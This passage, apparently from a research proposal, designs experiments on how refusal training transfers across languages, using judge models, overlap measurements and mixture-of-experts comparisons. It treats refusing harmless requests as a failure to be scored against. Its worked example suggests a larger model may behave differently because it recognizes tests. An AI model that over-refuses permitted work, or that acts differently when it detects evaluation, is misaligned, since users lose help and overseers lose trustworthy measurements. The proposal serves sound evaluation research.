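If a model refused every request, its alignment training would appear to transfer perfectly, so the tests must include harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. The score could be the log-odds of refusing a dangerous request minus the log-odds of refusing a harmless one. More than one judge should score the responses. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI models score the same 100 completions, the two agreed only moderately (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), even though their main judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when it rescored completions. People who speak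 the languages would also need to check a sample.

To estimate the overlap, researchers could calculate the gradient of the refusal score in each context and use the first-order rule to predict the transfer ratio. They should also measure the overlap by ablation, as Han and colleagues did for skills. They should take both measurements before training, because refusal training could itself create overlap, and a later measurement might then reflect transfer without explaining it.

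Changing the overlap is the hardest step, but mixture-of-experts models make it possible. The rule that balances work among experts during pretraining strongly affects how specialized they become, so researchers could train two models of each size that differ only in this rule. They would then need to check that both were equally competent in the untrained contexts. A simpler test in dense models would restrict refusal training to neurons used in both contexts, then compare the result with training the same number of neurons used mainly for English. This test would not change the overlap, but it would show whether transfer happens through the shared neurons.

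Suppose the small model has an overlap of 0.30 and a transfer ratio of 0.60, while the large one has an overlap of 0.15 and a transfer ratio of 0.40. The researchers then raise the large model's overlap to 0.30. If its transfer ratio rises to 0.60, specialization can account for the whole difference between the models. If it rises only to 0.45, specialization accounts for a quarter of the difference, and something else must explain the rest, such as the language of the replies or the large model being better at recognizing tests.

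If changing the overlap had no effect on transfer, the contexts might share a decision that the overlap measure did not detect.

The researchers should train the largest model last and publish their prediction for it beforehand. A correct prediction would give developers some reason to trust the trend for a model a few times larger, but much less reason for one a hundred times larger.
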